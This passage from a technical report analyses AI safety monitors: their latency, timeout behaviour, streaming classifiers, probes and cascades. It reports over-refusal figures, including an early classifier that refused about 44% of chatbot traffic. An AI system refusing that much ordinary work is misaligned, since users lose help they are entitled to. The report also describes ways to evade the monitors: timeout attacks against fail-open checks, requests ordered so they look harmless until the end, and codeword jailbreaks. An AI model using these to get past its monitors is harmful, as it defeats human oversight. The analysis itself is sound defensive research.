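| Pal and colleagues | One verdict, at 5 to 50 requests a second on one AI chip, without network time | Median 19–25 ms; 90th percentile 57–61 ms; 99th percentile 77–104 ms |
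| *ADTGuard* | Extra time to the first token, including the first verdict, for prompts of 128 to 2,048 tokens | 22–25 ms |
| *SentGuard* | One verdict on an unfinished answer | Mean 36 ms |
| *Protect* | Verdict on text, without the explanation | Median 65 ms |
| OpenAI | Jailbreak check with four different models | Median 1.5–7.4 s; 95th percentile 2.1–12.2 s |

The Uber test is the most informative because it varies the load and reports the slow cases. The median delay stayed at or below 25 milliseconds at every load. The 99th percentile, the delay that only the slowest 1% of checks exceed, passed 100 milliseconds at 30 requests a second. At 50 requests a second, about one check every two seconds took longer than 104 milliseconds, which can't be seen from the median or the average. Each exchange needs two checks, so if slow checks occur independently, about 2% of exchanges would include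 at least one from the slowest 1%.

OpenAI's figures show that a slower check isn't necessarily a better one. GPT-5 took a median of 7.4 seconds and GPT-4.1 took 3.0. At a false-flag rate of 1%, GPT-5 had a recall of 99.7% and GPT-4.1 had 100%. The fastest model, GPT-4.1 mini, took 1.5 seconds but had a recall of zero at that false-flag rate. Even if a service ran the GPT-5 check on the prompt while the generator worked, half its users would wait at least 7.4 seconds for the first word.

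*ADTGuard* also slows the generator. A 1,024-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt took 21.7 seconds with the monitor and 19.3 without it, an increase of about 12%. The writing speed fell from about 53 tokens a second to 47, which is still much faster than people read. The wait for the first token grew proportionally more, nearly doubling from 25 to 46 milliseconds after a 128-token prompt.

#### Which figures can be compared

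OpenAI's slowest median is about 300 times Uber's, but this ratio doesn't measure relative efficiency because the two checks do different work. Uber's monitor runs on a nearby machine, reads a text of limited length and outputs one token. OpenAI's check reads conversations of several turns, and some of the models write out their reasoning before they answer. The figures from *SentGuard* and *Protect* can't be ranked against each other because one is a mean and the other a median.

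Even figures from the same team for the same model can differ widely. Pal and colleagues report a median of 95 milliseconds for their chosen model when they compared candidates, and 19 to 25 milliseconds in a later load test. They attribute a reduction of about 30% to their new serving system, which is too little to explain the whole difference, so other conditions must have changed too.

Comparisons within a single test, such as OpenAI's between its four models or Uber's between light and heavy load, are safer but can still be uneven. *Protect* reports that several open monitors took different times on the same user query mainly because the instructions each one needs differ in length.

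Developers produced the table's figures for their own checks. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, compared monitors from many developers on the same 450 prompts. It partnered with NVIDIA, which makes several of the monitors, though it describes its analysis as independent. It ran every model on the same class of NVIDIA chip except OpenAI's moderation service, which it had to reach over the internet, so only OpenAI's time includes network delay. The test sent one request at a time and reported average delays, so it can't show how the monitors perform when requests queue up. It covered only prompts, so it doesn't measure the wait for a generator's text.

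In October 2026, Red Hat, which sells AI software to businesses, published *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), which compares its own guardrails with a model called Jev on safety performance, cost and latency. *Routing Agents with Jev and Laya* (Dubois, 2026) explains that a developer sends Jev a description of a situation and a fixed set of questions. Jev returns answers in a set format, with probabilities, so the developer's software doesn't have to interpret free text or ask again when a reply is malformed. An open-source counterpart, Laya, can run on a company's own machines, which avoids sending requests to an outside provider. A fair comparison of delay between models like these and conventional guardrails would use the same text, hardware and load, and report network time separately.

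Red Hat is comparing its own product with an outside one, as other sellers do. Fiddler AI's *2025 benchmarks report* compares guardrails on speed, cost and accuracy using identical tests on public data. This makes the comparison fairer, but the seller still chooses the tests and how to set up its rivals' products. A developer would learn more by timing the candidates on its own traffic at its busiest hour.

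### When a check runs out of time

Some checks will always be slow, so a service needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when a check exceeds it. Bhavsar's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide published by the software company Splunk, gives 50 to 200 milliseconds as the range for the limit in production systems and recommends choosing the rule explicitly. The service can show the unchecked text ("fail open"), withhold it ("fail closed"), or fall back on a simpler check, such as a keyword list.

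Tools differ in what they do by default when a check doesn't produce a result. If a check in OpenAI's library fails to run, for example because the developer misspelled a model's name, the library by default carries on as if the text had passed. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, which is a confusing name because the mode lets unchecked text through. Its stricter "fail-secure" mode raises an error that the application has to handle. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation for *gpt oss safeguard*, the software by default treats text as a violation if it can't find a verdict in the monitor's reply.

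Suppose 1% of the 10 million daily checks in the cost example run out of time, which is close to what a 100-millisecond limit would produce in Uber's test at 50 requests a second. If the service fails closed, it withholds about 100,000 harmless answers a day. At $0.05 each, that costs $5,000, more than all the waiting and wrong blocks in the original example. If it fails open, only about one of the day's 100 violations goes unchecked. So failing closed is worth its cost only if a violation does more than about $5,300 of harm.

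A simpler fallback check might be better than either. One with 50% recall and a 0.05% false-flag rate would stop half of the violations that failing open would let through and wrongly block only about 50 answers a day.

This calculation assumes that checks on violations are no more likely to time out than checks on other answers, but an attacker may be able to change that. Long texts take longer to check, so an attacker might use one to cause a timeout and get past a monitor that fails open. Uber's system limits the effect of long texts on other users by rejecting those over 4,096 tokens, about 2.1% of its traffic, before they reach the chip. A service that does this must still decide whether to answer those requests.

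If the monitor is down for an hour, a service that fails open gives more than 400,000 unchecked answers, of which about four would be violations in the example, while a service that fails closed gives no answers. A company could reasonably let a general chatbot fail open and make a medical assistant fail closed.

A service that releases text in checked chunks needs its strictest time limit only for the first chunk. A 50-token chunk is about 37 words, which most people take several seconds to read. If the check on the second chunk is slow, the service can give it another second or two, or try again on a different machine, before the user runs out of text.

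### Delay and computing cost

A check can use a lot of computing time without adding much delay. In the *SentGuard* simulation, the same 16 checks can add 36 milliseconds or 576. *Protect* also uses computing time to write an explanation after its verdict, but the user doesn't wait for it.

zihaoliu, in *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, reports a small test of NeMo Guardrails in which the added delay was negligible but the average request used 1,084 tokens instead of 656, an increase of 65%. Each request paid for a check on the prompt and another on the answer, as well as for the answer itself. The figures come from one blogger's set-up, and the percentage would be lower for longer answers if the instructions for the checks made up much of the extra text.

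Chunk size also affects how much computation the monitor needs. With 50-token chunks and 50 tokens of carried-over context, it reads 950 tokens to check a 500-token answer. With 200-token chunks and the same context, it reads 600, but the user waits three seconds longer for the first words.

A developer can also reduce delay by paying for spare capacity. In Uber's load test, the chip was never more than 65% busy, which helped keep queues short. Running each chip closer to its limit would lower the cost per check, but more checks would miss the 100-millisecond target.

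## Experiments with monitors that judge unfinished text

Releasing an answer in checked pieces shortens the wait for the first words, but the monitor has to judge each piece without seeing the text that follows. For example, a chatbot asked how to photograph a wedding might write, "Shoot the bride and groom from behind a tree, where they can't see you, with a long lens." Until the word "lens" arrives, the sentence could be read as advice for a sniper. Streaming monitors usually receive the prompt as well, which helps in a case like this.

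A monitor can also wrongly judge an answer safe because it opens harmlessly. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer that begins by calling poaching illegal and damaging to local communities, then says "However" and offers a step-by-step guide to it.

### Classifiers trained on whole answers

Many monitors are trained on complete answers, each with a single label. To test how well such classifiers judge unfinished answers, Li and colleagues trained several this way, then had each one judge the test answers again after every new token. A classifier flagged an answer once enough of those judgments were "harmful". The table gives recall first, then the false-flag rate.

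| Parameters | Trained and tested on whole answers | Trained on whole answers, tested on fragments | Trained for fragments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 billion | 94.5% / 3.2% | 90.6% / 12.4% | 95.2% / 3.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 98.3% / 1.9% | 98.7% / 20.8% | 98.0% / 2.1% |
| 7 billion | 92.3% / 6.7% | 98.4% / 36.8% | 97.2% / 2.3% |

False alarms were the main problem. The largest classifier wrongly flagged more than a third of the harmless answers when it was given them as fragments, even though its rule required about ten judgments of "harmful" before flagging an answer. *FreoStream* (2026), a paper on another streaming monitor, lists blocking sensitive but harmless text as a common weakness of monitors that lack access to the text that follows.

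### Labels for individual words

The last column of the table shows Li and colleagues' own design, the streaming content monitor, which they trained on labels for individual words. A language model first marked the harmful sentences in each harmful answer. The researchers then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful, and words such as "the" and "of" as harmless.

This rule is crude. For example, it labels the word "email" as harmful in a sentence about breaking into someone's email. But Li and colleagues tried two subtler methods, including asking a language model to delete as few words as possible to make an answer harmless, and found that these produced less reliable labels.

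During training, a second scorer rates the whole answer. Training penalizes the model when this rating conflicts with the token scores, for example when an answer is rated harmful but none of its tokens are. The token scores therefore partly reflect how answers tend to end. The developers remove the second scorer before use.

The finished monitor stops an answer once four tokens, not necessarily in a row, have scored above a threshold. Raising the required number of tokens from one to ten increased precision from about 84% to 98% but lowered recall from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a low number for a children's service and a higher one for customer support.

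On average, the monitor stopped a harmful answer 18% of the way through. It caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of the text and over 80% within the first 30%. Harmful answers in this dataset average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. About a third of the words in those answers are labelled harmful, and they are spread fairly evenly, so a user watching the text arrive might have seen about 25 harmful words before the monitor stopped the answer. Li and colleagues did not measure delay in seconds.

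The test was probably easier than live use. It used a tenth of the researchers' own dataset, from which they had removed any harmless answer containing a sentence that the labelling model labelled harmful. The number of harmless answers fell from 29,564 to 16,245 during preparation, and the removed answers probably include many of the hardest for a monitor to classify.

### Finding the token where harm begins

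In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) label the point where an answer turns harmful. Their monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, comes from Alibaba's Qwen team in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The "Qwen3Guard Technical Report" describes a test for finding the token at which an answer becomes unsafe or "controversial", meaning that reasonable policies would differ on it. The answer is cut off at a token, and several language models continue it from there. A version of Qwen3Guard that reads whole answers then classifies the results. If at least 85% are unsafe or controversial, the token is a candidate.

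That test alone would flag harmless words, because some models go on to write harmful text whatever the last word was. A candidate token must therefore also pass a second test, in which another model reads only the text up to that token and judges it unsafe without guessing what follows. The first token to pass both tests is the boundary. Tokens before it are labelled safe, and the boundary token and all later ones are labelled unsafe or controversial.

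In use, the monitor scores every token and flags an answer when two tokens in a row are rated unsafe. A strict setting also treats controversial tokens as unsafe, while a loose setting does not.

#### What the F1 score measures

Zhao and colleagues report their results as F1, which combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

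The F1 score is high only if both precision and recall are high. Papers usually report it multiplied by 100, so a monitor with 100% recall and 50% precision scores 67.

Across seven English test sets, the largest streaming version averages 81.1 and the equivalent that reads whole answers averages 83.9, so not seeing the ending lowers the average by about three points. Both averages use whichever setting, strict or loose, scored better on each test set, but a live service couldn't make that choice for each answer.

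#### Position and delay

In a separate test of timing, people marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 harmful answers. The monitor's first flag fell inside that sentence in nearly 86% of cases, so a user watching the text arrive would typically have seen part of one harmful sentence. The monitor did less well on 569 samples that included both a model's reasoning and its answer, flagging about 67% of them within the first 128 tokens.

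The report measures "detection latency" in tokens, which shows where in the text the monitor reacted but not how long it took. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) timed the smallest version on a single graphics card that also ran a generator of the same size. The monitor raised the time per token from about 3.0 to 5.5 milliseconds, an increase of 86%. That still allows about 180 tokens a second, far faster than people read, but it nearly halves the generator's speed.

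### Forecasting harm before it appears

The opening "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" contains nothing harmful yet, so it would count as safe under Zhao and colleagues' labels. StreamGuard, the monitor in *Predict, Don't React*, instead estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be.

Its training targets come from sampling possible endings. The developers take a prompt and the first part of an answer, and have four language models write four continuations each. The whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard gives each of the 16 completed answers a score s between 0 and 1. The target for the unfinished text is the average:

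v = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆) / 16

If 12 of the 16 endings to the synthesis sentence were working procedures that scored 1, and the other four were refusals or textbook overviews that scored 0, the target would be 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low target because most of its continuations are harmless, even if the original answer turned out to be harmful. A complete answer's target is its true label.

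StreamGuard scores the text after each token and flags it when two scores in a row exceed 0.5, so it can stop the synthesis answer before any of the procedure appears. But if a forecast of a 0.75 probability of harm is correct, one in four of the answers stopped at that point would have been harmless.

The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. A live generator that refuses more often than the four sampled models will do less harm than StreamGuard predicts. In one comparison, taking all the continuations from Llama 3 8B produced a monitor that flagged 93.8% of harmful answers by the end of the first harmful sentence, while taking them all from Qwen2.5 7B produced one that flagged only 85.9%.

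#### Results against Qwen3Guard-Stream

The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard averages an F1 of 81.9 across six sets of answers, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size in its strict setting. More than half of that difference comes from one test set, SafeRLHF. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen monitor scores 81.0, so StreamGuard leads its best rival by 0.9 points.

The developers also ran both monitors on the 813 answers with a marked harmful sentence. They counted a flag as on time if it came before or during that sentence. Zhao and colleagues used a stricter measure, which gave early flags no credit.

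| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| StreamGuard, 8 billion | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| StreamGuard, 1 billion, built on Llama 3 | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| StreamGuard, 1 billion, built on Gemma 3 | 92.3% | 4.2% | 3.5% |

The Gemma-based version had the lowest miss rate, 3.5%, or about 28 of the 813 answers. But it was late more often than the other versions, so it caught no more answers in time than they did. A detection can also count as "on time" when the monitor fires on the last word of the harmful sentence, after the user has seen all of it.

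On XSTest, a test set with safe answers that resemble unsafe ones, the false-flag rate was 4.5% for the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard and 4.6% for the competing Qwen model. The higher catch rate therefore didn't come from flagging text indiscriminately.

The 8-billion-parameter monitor took an average of 9.5 milliseconds per decision, and the Gemma-based one took 3.7. A Llama generator with 8 billion parameters wrote a token every 9.8 milliseconds on the same kind of chip, so the larger monitor only just kept up. A 70-billion-parameter generator took about 99 milliseconds per token, far longer than either monitor needed for a decision.

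### Judging a clause at a time

*SentGuard* describes a monitor that waits for a comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark before it checks the text. The resulting "sentences" average about ten tokens. The rule makes no exception for decimals, so a chunk can end in the middle of "3.5". A list without punctuation can run on for a long time before the monitor checks it.

The developers cut about 7,700 labelled conversations into about 52,600 partial ones. In a harmful answer, fragments that stop before the first harmful sentence are labelled "safe". Fragments that run up to three chunks past that point are labelled "unsafe", as is the whole answer. The developers trained the monitor first on whole answers, then on a mix of whole answers and fragments. It outputs "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", and in the main tests either of the last two stops the answer.

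Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful answers within the first two chunks and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe answers at some point. The corresponding figures were 69.6% and 9.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, and 66.3% and 17.8% for GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that the developers prompted but did not train for the task. GPT-5.5's results suggest that general ability doesn't remove the difficulty of judging unfinished text.

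One of the five test sets was the developers' own, built in the same way as the training data. On that set, SentGuard caught 89.8% of harmful answers within two chunks and the Qwen monitor caught 36.9%, a difference of 53 points. On the other four, SentGuard averaged 90.7% and the Qwen monitor 77.8%, a difference of 13 points, with similar false-flag rates.

#### How much the fragments helped

The developers also trained a version of SentGuard on whole answers only. On the public test set WildGuardTest, it caught 61.3% of harmful answers within two chunks, compared with 88.7% for the version also trained on fragments. Monitors built on four base models, from 3 to 30 billion parameters, performed almost identically on the developers' own test set, so the training data seems to matter more than model size.

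This comparison gives no false-flag rates for the version trained only on whole answers, so part of the improvement might come from flagging more text overall. Li and colleagues' comparison is stronger on this point because it shows false flags falling sharply while recall stays high.

SentGuard holds back each chunk of text until that chunk passes its safety check. When it caught a harmful answer, it did so at chunk 1.72 on average, so the user would have seen an average of less than one chunk, or about seven tokens.

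### How early is early?

The four monitors' results on timing are hard to compare because each study measured something different.

| Monitor | What stops the answer | How early it reacted | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming content monitor, Li and colleagues | Four flagged tokens | After 18% of the answer, on average | None |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Two flagged tokens in a row | Inside the first harmful sentence in 86% of cases | About 2.6 ms added per token (smallest version) |
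| StreamGuard, 8 billion | Two scores in a row above 0.5 | By the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases | 9.5 ms per decision |
| SentGuard | One flagged chunk | Within the first two chunks in 90.5% of cases | 36 ms per check |

The percentage of an answer that a monitor reads before flagging it can mislead, because it depends on the answer's length. SentGuard read 26.7% of the average harmful answer in the BeaverTails test set before flagging it, but only 4.7% in WildGuardTest, where the answers are longer. The numbers of tokens it saved imply that it read about the same amount in both, roughly 23 tokens in BeaverTails and 22 in WildGuardTest.

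Figures that leave out missed answers also make a monitor look better than it is. *PGuard* reports that 86.3% of the harmful answers its monitor detected were flagged within the first 10% of the text. A monitor that detected only one harmful answer in ten, but always at the first word, would score 100% on this measure.

Counting from the start of the answer also rewards a monitor for flagging text before any harm has appeared. A monitor that flagged every answer at its first token would get a perfect score for early detection.

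A larger problem is that in 91% of the 813 test answers Zhao and colleagues collected, the first sentence is already harmful. Because the monitor has also read the prompt, it may only need to detect that the model is complying with a harmful request. The test results are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle the pesticide answer described earlier, which becomes dangerous several paragraphs in. Only about 73 of the test answers turn harmful after the first sentence.

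### False flags in ordinary traffic

These test sets contain a far higher share of violations than live traffic does, and F1 depends heavily on that share. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-flag rate has an F1 of 94 when half the answers are violations, but 15 when 0.1% are, as in the earlier example of 100,000 answers.

Zibakhsh and colleagues come closer to live conditions by fixing the false-flag rate first. They adjusted the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream until it flagged at most 5%, and then at most 1%, of a sample of safe answers, and tested it on the 813 harmful answers. The last two columns below apply their results to the earlier cost example, with 10 million answers and 100 violations a day, and $0.05 for each wrong block.

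| False-flag limit | Recall | Median tokens from start of harm to flag | Wrong blocks a day | Their cost per violation caught |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 84.7% | 7 | 500,000 | $295 |
| 1% | 61.0% | 17 | 100,000 | $82 |

Under the tighter 1% limit on false flags, the monitor catches fewer violations and takes longer to flag them. That limit is still 20 times the false-flag rate assumed in the cost example, where the monitor caught 95% of violations.

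The real number of wrong blocks could be much lower, because safe answers in safety test sets often deal with sensitive subjects, while most live conversations are about things like recipes and spreadsheets. But none of these studies ran its monitor on a random sample of ordinary traffic, so the false-flag rate there, which matters most when weighing a check's drawbacks, remains unknown.

### Disputed labels and rival systems

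People disagree about where harm begins in an answer. Zhao and colleagues asked annotators to mark sentences rather than individual tokens because agreement on tokens was low, then dropped the answers on which annotators still disagreed. The remaining 813 answers are therefore the clearer cases.

Public test sets also differ in what they count as harmful. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream checks prompts, switching from its strict setting to its loose one lowers its F1 from 85.7 to 75.5 on one public test set, Aegis, but raises it from 74.0 to 80.3 on another, from OpenAI, because the two sets follow different content rules. These differences are smaller for answers than for prompts, according to Zhao and colleagues, but they can easily exceed the 1.5 points that separate StreamGuard from its rival.

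The monitors also share some of their labels. Qwen3Guard scored the continuations from which StreamGuard learned, so StreamGuard may have inherited its blind spots.

In every study, the new monitor's developers chose the tests and ran or selected the comparisons. SentGuard, for example, has the highest average F1 on whole answers, 88.7 against 88.5 for Qwen3Guard, but excluding its developers' own test set puts Qwen3Guard ahead by 86.8 to 86.2. Scores for the same monitor also differ between papers. On SafeRLHF, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores at most 70.5 in its own report and 93.2 in *SentGuard*, a gap so large that the two teams must have used different versions of the data or different scoring rules.

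All these tests replay fixed answers, so they don't show what happens when a user adapts after being blocked. Someone who knew that a monitor reacts to openings that agree to the request could ask for a page of harmless history first, or ask for the dangerous steps in an order that seems harmless until the end. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that reworded or disguised text may get past their monitor.

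## Experiments with cheaper monitors: probes and cascades

Every monitor in the previous section is a separate language model, so a service that uses one has to run two models for each answer. Anthropic has published several attempts to reduce the extra computation, from a pair of classifiers in early 2025 to a system a year later that needs about 3.5% as much.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

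In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained monitors to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model used the list to write harmful and harmless examples. The researchers then had the examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten as jailbreaks to vary the training data.

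One classifier read the prompt and another read the answer. The second gave a new score after every token, estimating whether the full answer would be harmful, so the service could stop the stream partway.

An early version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which made it useless in practice. An improved version covered only chemical weapons and used classifiers built on Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It required 23.7% more computation. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that this rise was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

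### Reading the answer together with its prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) started from a weakness in that design. A classifier that reads only the answer can't decode an answer written in a private code. If the prompt tells the generator to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", the answer may look like cooking advice. An attacker can also scatter the pieces of a question through a long computer program and have the generator put them back together, so that the prompt looks harmless too.

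Their replacement, the exchange classifier, evaluates the prompt first, then evaluates the prompt and answer together as each batch of answer tokens arrives. The system stores its computations on the earlier text so it doesn't have to process that text again for each batch.

This classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair because a Haiku-sized model replaced the smaller one that had read the answers. But attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt.

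### What a cascade costs

To bring the cost down, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of the accurate one. Call the cost of the first stage c₁, the cost of the second stage c₂, and the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates e. Every exchange incurs c₁, and a share e also incurs c₂, so the average cost per exchange is

c₁ + e × c₂

In this cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. With the second stage's cost, c₂, set to 1, the expected total is 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433, or 43% of the cost of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total (0.333/0.433).

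Most of the remaining savings are therefore in the first stage. Halving its cost would cut the total by 38%, while halving the escalation rate would cut it by 12%.

The new system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, mainly because of its updated second-stage classifier. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to that classifier alone, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, less than the 2.3 predicted by the simple formula.

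The first stage of a cascade can have a high false-flag rate without annoying users, because it escalates an exchange instead of refusing it. But the second stage can't catch a violation that the first stage misses. If the first stage escalates 98% of violations and the second flags 95% of those, the overall recall is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, and improving the second stage can't raise it above 98%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data.

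### How a probe scores an answer

The next step was to replace the first stage with a probe, which takes almost no computation. A generator writes each token by passing the text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The generator normally discards these numbers after using them.

Write ψₜ for the activations of all the layers at token t, joined into one list. The probe calculates

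zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here w contains one learned weight for each activation, b is a learned constant, and e is the base of natural logarithms. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and b, and converts the total into a probability. A total of 0 becomes 50%, 3 becomes 95% and −3 becomes 5%.

Probes suit streaming because the generator has to calculate the activations anyway, so a new score is ready with every token. The activations also depend on all the text so far, including the prompt, so a probe scores the answer in context without processing the earlier text again.

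#### Smoothing the scores

To keep an isolated spike from stopping an answer, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over a sliding window of M tokens during training:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

The monitor averages scores over a window of 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the average is −3.25, which corresponds to about a 4% probability of harm, so the answer continues. On its own, the token that scored 8 would have a 99.97% probability of harm.

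Smoothing makes the probe slower to react. If the scores switch from −4 to 4 and stay there, the average doesn't rise above zero until the ninth high-scoring token, which takes about 0.18 seconds at 50 tokens a second. Cunningham and colleagues tried windows from 1 to 64 tokens and got the best results at around 16.

In live use, they replace the window with an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into a running average. The system then stores one number per answer instead of the last 16 scores.

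#### Learning from labels for whole exchanges

The training data labels each exchange as harmful or harmless but doesn't mark where the harm begins. Suppose two answers share the same harmless opening and only one goes on to give a dangerous procedure. The opening then appears once with each label, and if every token counts equally in training, the probe learns to give it a 50% probability of harm.

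Cunningham and colleagues solve this with a weighted loss. The loss is the penalty that training tries to minimise:

L = Σ aₜ × ℓ(y, z̄ₜ)

aₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and ℓ is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong probability. The weights aₜ add up to 1 over the exchange, and the second sum runs over all its scored tokens s. The setting τ, which is 1 here, controls how much more weight tokens with high scores get.

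In a three-token exchange with smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3, the third token gets 99.8% of the weight. The table compares the resulting penalty with a plain average.

| Label of the exchange | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with the weighted loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has detected the harm by the third token, and the penalty for rating the opening safe is almost zero. If the exchange is harmless, the high third score is a false alarm that would have stopped the answer, and the penalty is about three times as high as under equal weights.

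The right score for that shared opening would be 50% for StreamGuard, the forecasting monitor in the previous section, whereas the probe is meant to wait until harm appears. The weighted loss also requires no labels on individual words and no search for the token where harm begins.

On recorded attacks, smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best. Reading every layer also worked better than reading every second or fourth layer.

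### How little computation a probe needs

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving in computation with a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each activation. With 46 layers of 4,096 activations, that makes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters performs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is about 21,000 times as many.

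The dimensions they use differ from those in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which lists 62 layers and 5,376 activations per layer for the same model. With those dimensions, the probe needs about 667,000 operations, and the separate classifier still needs 12,000 times as many.

The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) are larger, with 12.6 million parameters, but this is still less than 0.2% as many as Llama-3.1-8B, the model they monitor. By the same rule, they need about 25 million operations per run. They read only the model's final layer and reached F1 scores of 99, 83 and 84 on three test sets.

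All these figures exclude the computation that produces the activations. That is fair when the probe reads the generator's activations, since the generator is already running, but a company that ran a second large model only to probe it would have to pay for that model too.

### The production system

In the final design, a probe scores every exchange while the generator writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

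z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −4. The combined score is −0.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 33%, so a low classifier score can outweigh a moderately high probe score.

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

| System | Main change | Relative computing cost | Live queries refused |
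|---|---|---:|---:|
| Last generation | Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads both | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Smaller classifier screens first, newer models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Probe screens first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 100 in the first row is the cost of the old classifiers, not of the generator. If those classifiers added 23.7% to the generator's cost, as in the 2025 study, a system that costs 3.5% as much would add about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives a similar figure of roughly 1% if the system ran on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

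The cascade formula explains most of the last drop. With c₁ close to zero, the average compute per exchange is about e × c₂, so a system that escalates 5.5% of exchanges should use about an eighteenth as much compute as one that runs the second stage on all of them.

#### The December 2025 shadow deployment

That 5.5% is the approximate share of traffic that the probe escalated during a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores live traffic without acting on its decisions. Anthropic ran the production system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The full system flagged 0.05% of queries.

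The second stage therefore flagged roughly one in 110 escalated queries. At 10 million queries a day, it would check 550,000 and clear about 545,000. A service that refused every query the probe escalated would refuse about 110 times as many queries as one that refused only those the second stage flagged.

Cunningham and colleagues don't separate correct flags from wrong ones, so 0.05% is roughly an upper limit on the false-flag rate. It happens to equal the rate assumed in the earlier cost example. They couldn't measure recall in deployment, because nobody knows how many violations the traffic contained.

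Anthropic describes the result as an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the increase in refusals across 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of individual queries that the system flagged. If each conversation had eight queries, and each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 0.4% of conversations would contain a flag.

The table gives a fairer comparison. The new system refused 0.050% of queries, about a third less than the 0.073% for Anthropic's own version of the last-generation system, but more than the 0.036% for the two-stage cascade. At 10 million queries a day, that increase over the cascade would mean about 1,400 more refusals daily. The comparison is still imperfect because the systems guarded different Claude models, whose users may ask different things.

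### Computing cost and delay

Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% by applying a cost per token to a sample of traffic, and the figures in the table compare amounts of computation, so none of these percentages measures how long a user waits.

Probes add less delay than separate classifiers when the monitor checks answers, according to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues of monitors that need little computation. A probe produces scores as the generator writes, while a separate classifier has to process the new tokens first. A cascade adds delay only to the exchanges it escalates.

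Suppose the second stage takes 0.3 seconds and the service withholds text until it finishes. If 5.5% of exchanges wait once, the average delay is 0.0165 seconds. In the earlier cost example, the break-even harm per violation was $66 when every exchange waited 0.3 seconds, and it would fall to about $6 here. The median added delay would be zero, but the 95th percentile would still be 0.3 seconds.

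Showing text while the second stage runs would remove the wait, but the unchecked text would come from exchanges that the probe had flagged as suspicious.

### Other tests of cheap monitors

Before building the production system, Anthropic compared several ways of reusing a generator's computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. They tested the monitors on about 6,500 harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. They also trained separate classifiers of different sizes for comparison.

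| Monitor | Illustrative cost, as a share of the generator's | Performance |
|---|---:|---|
| Probe on average activations | 0.1% | Worse than a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average of scores | 0.1% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
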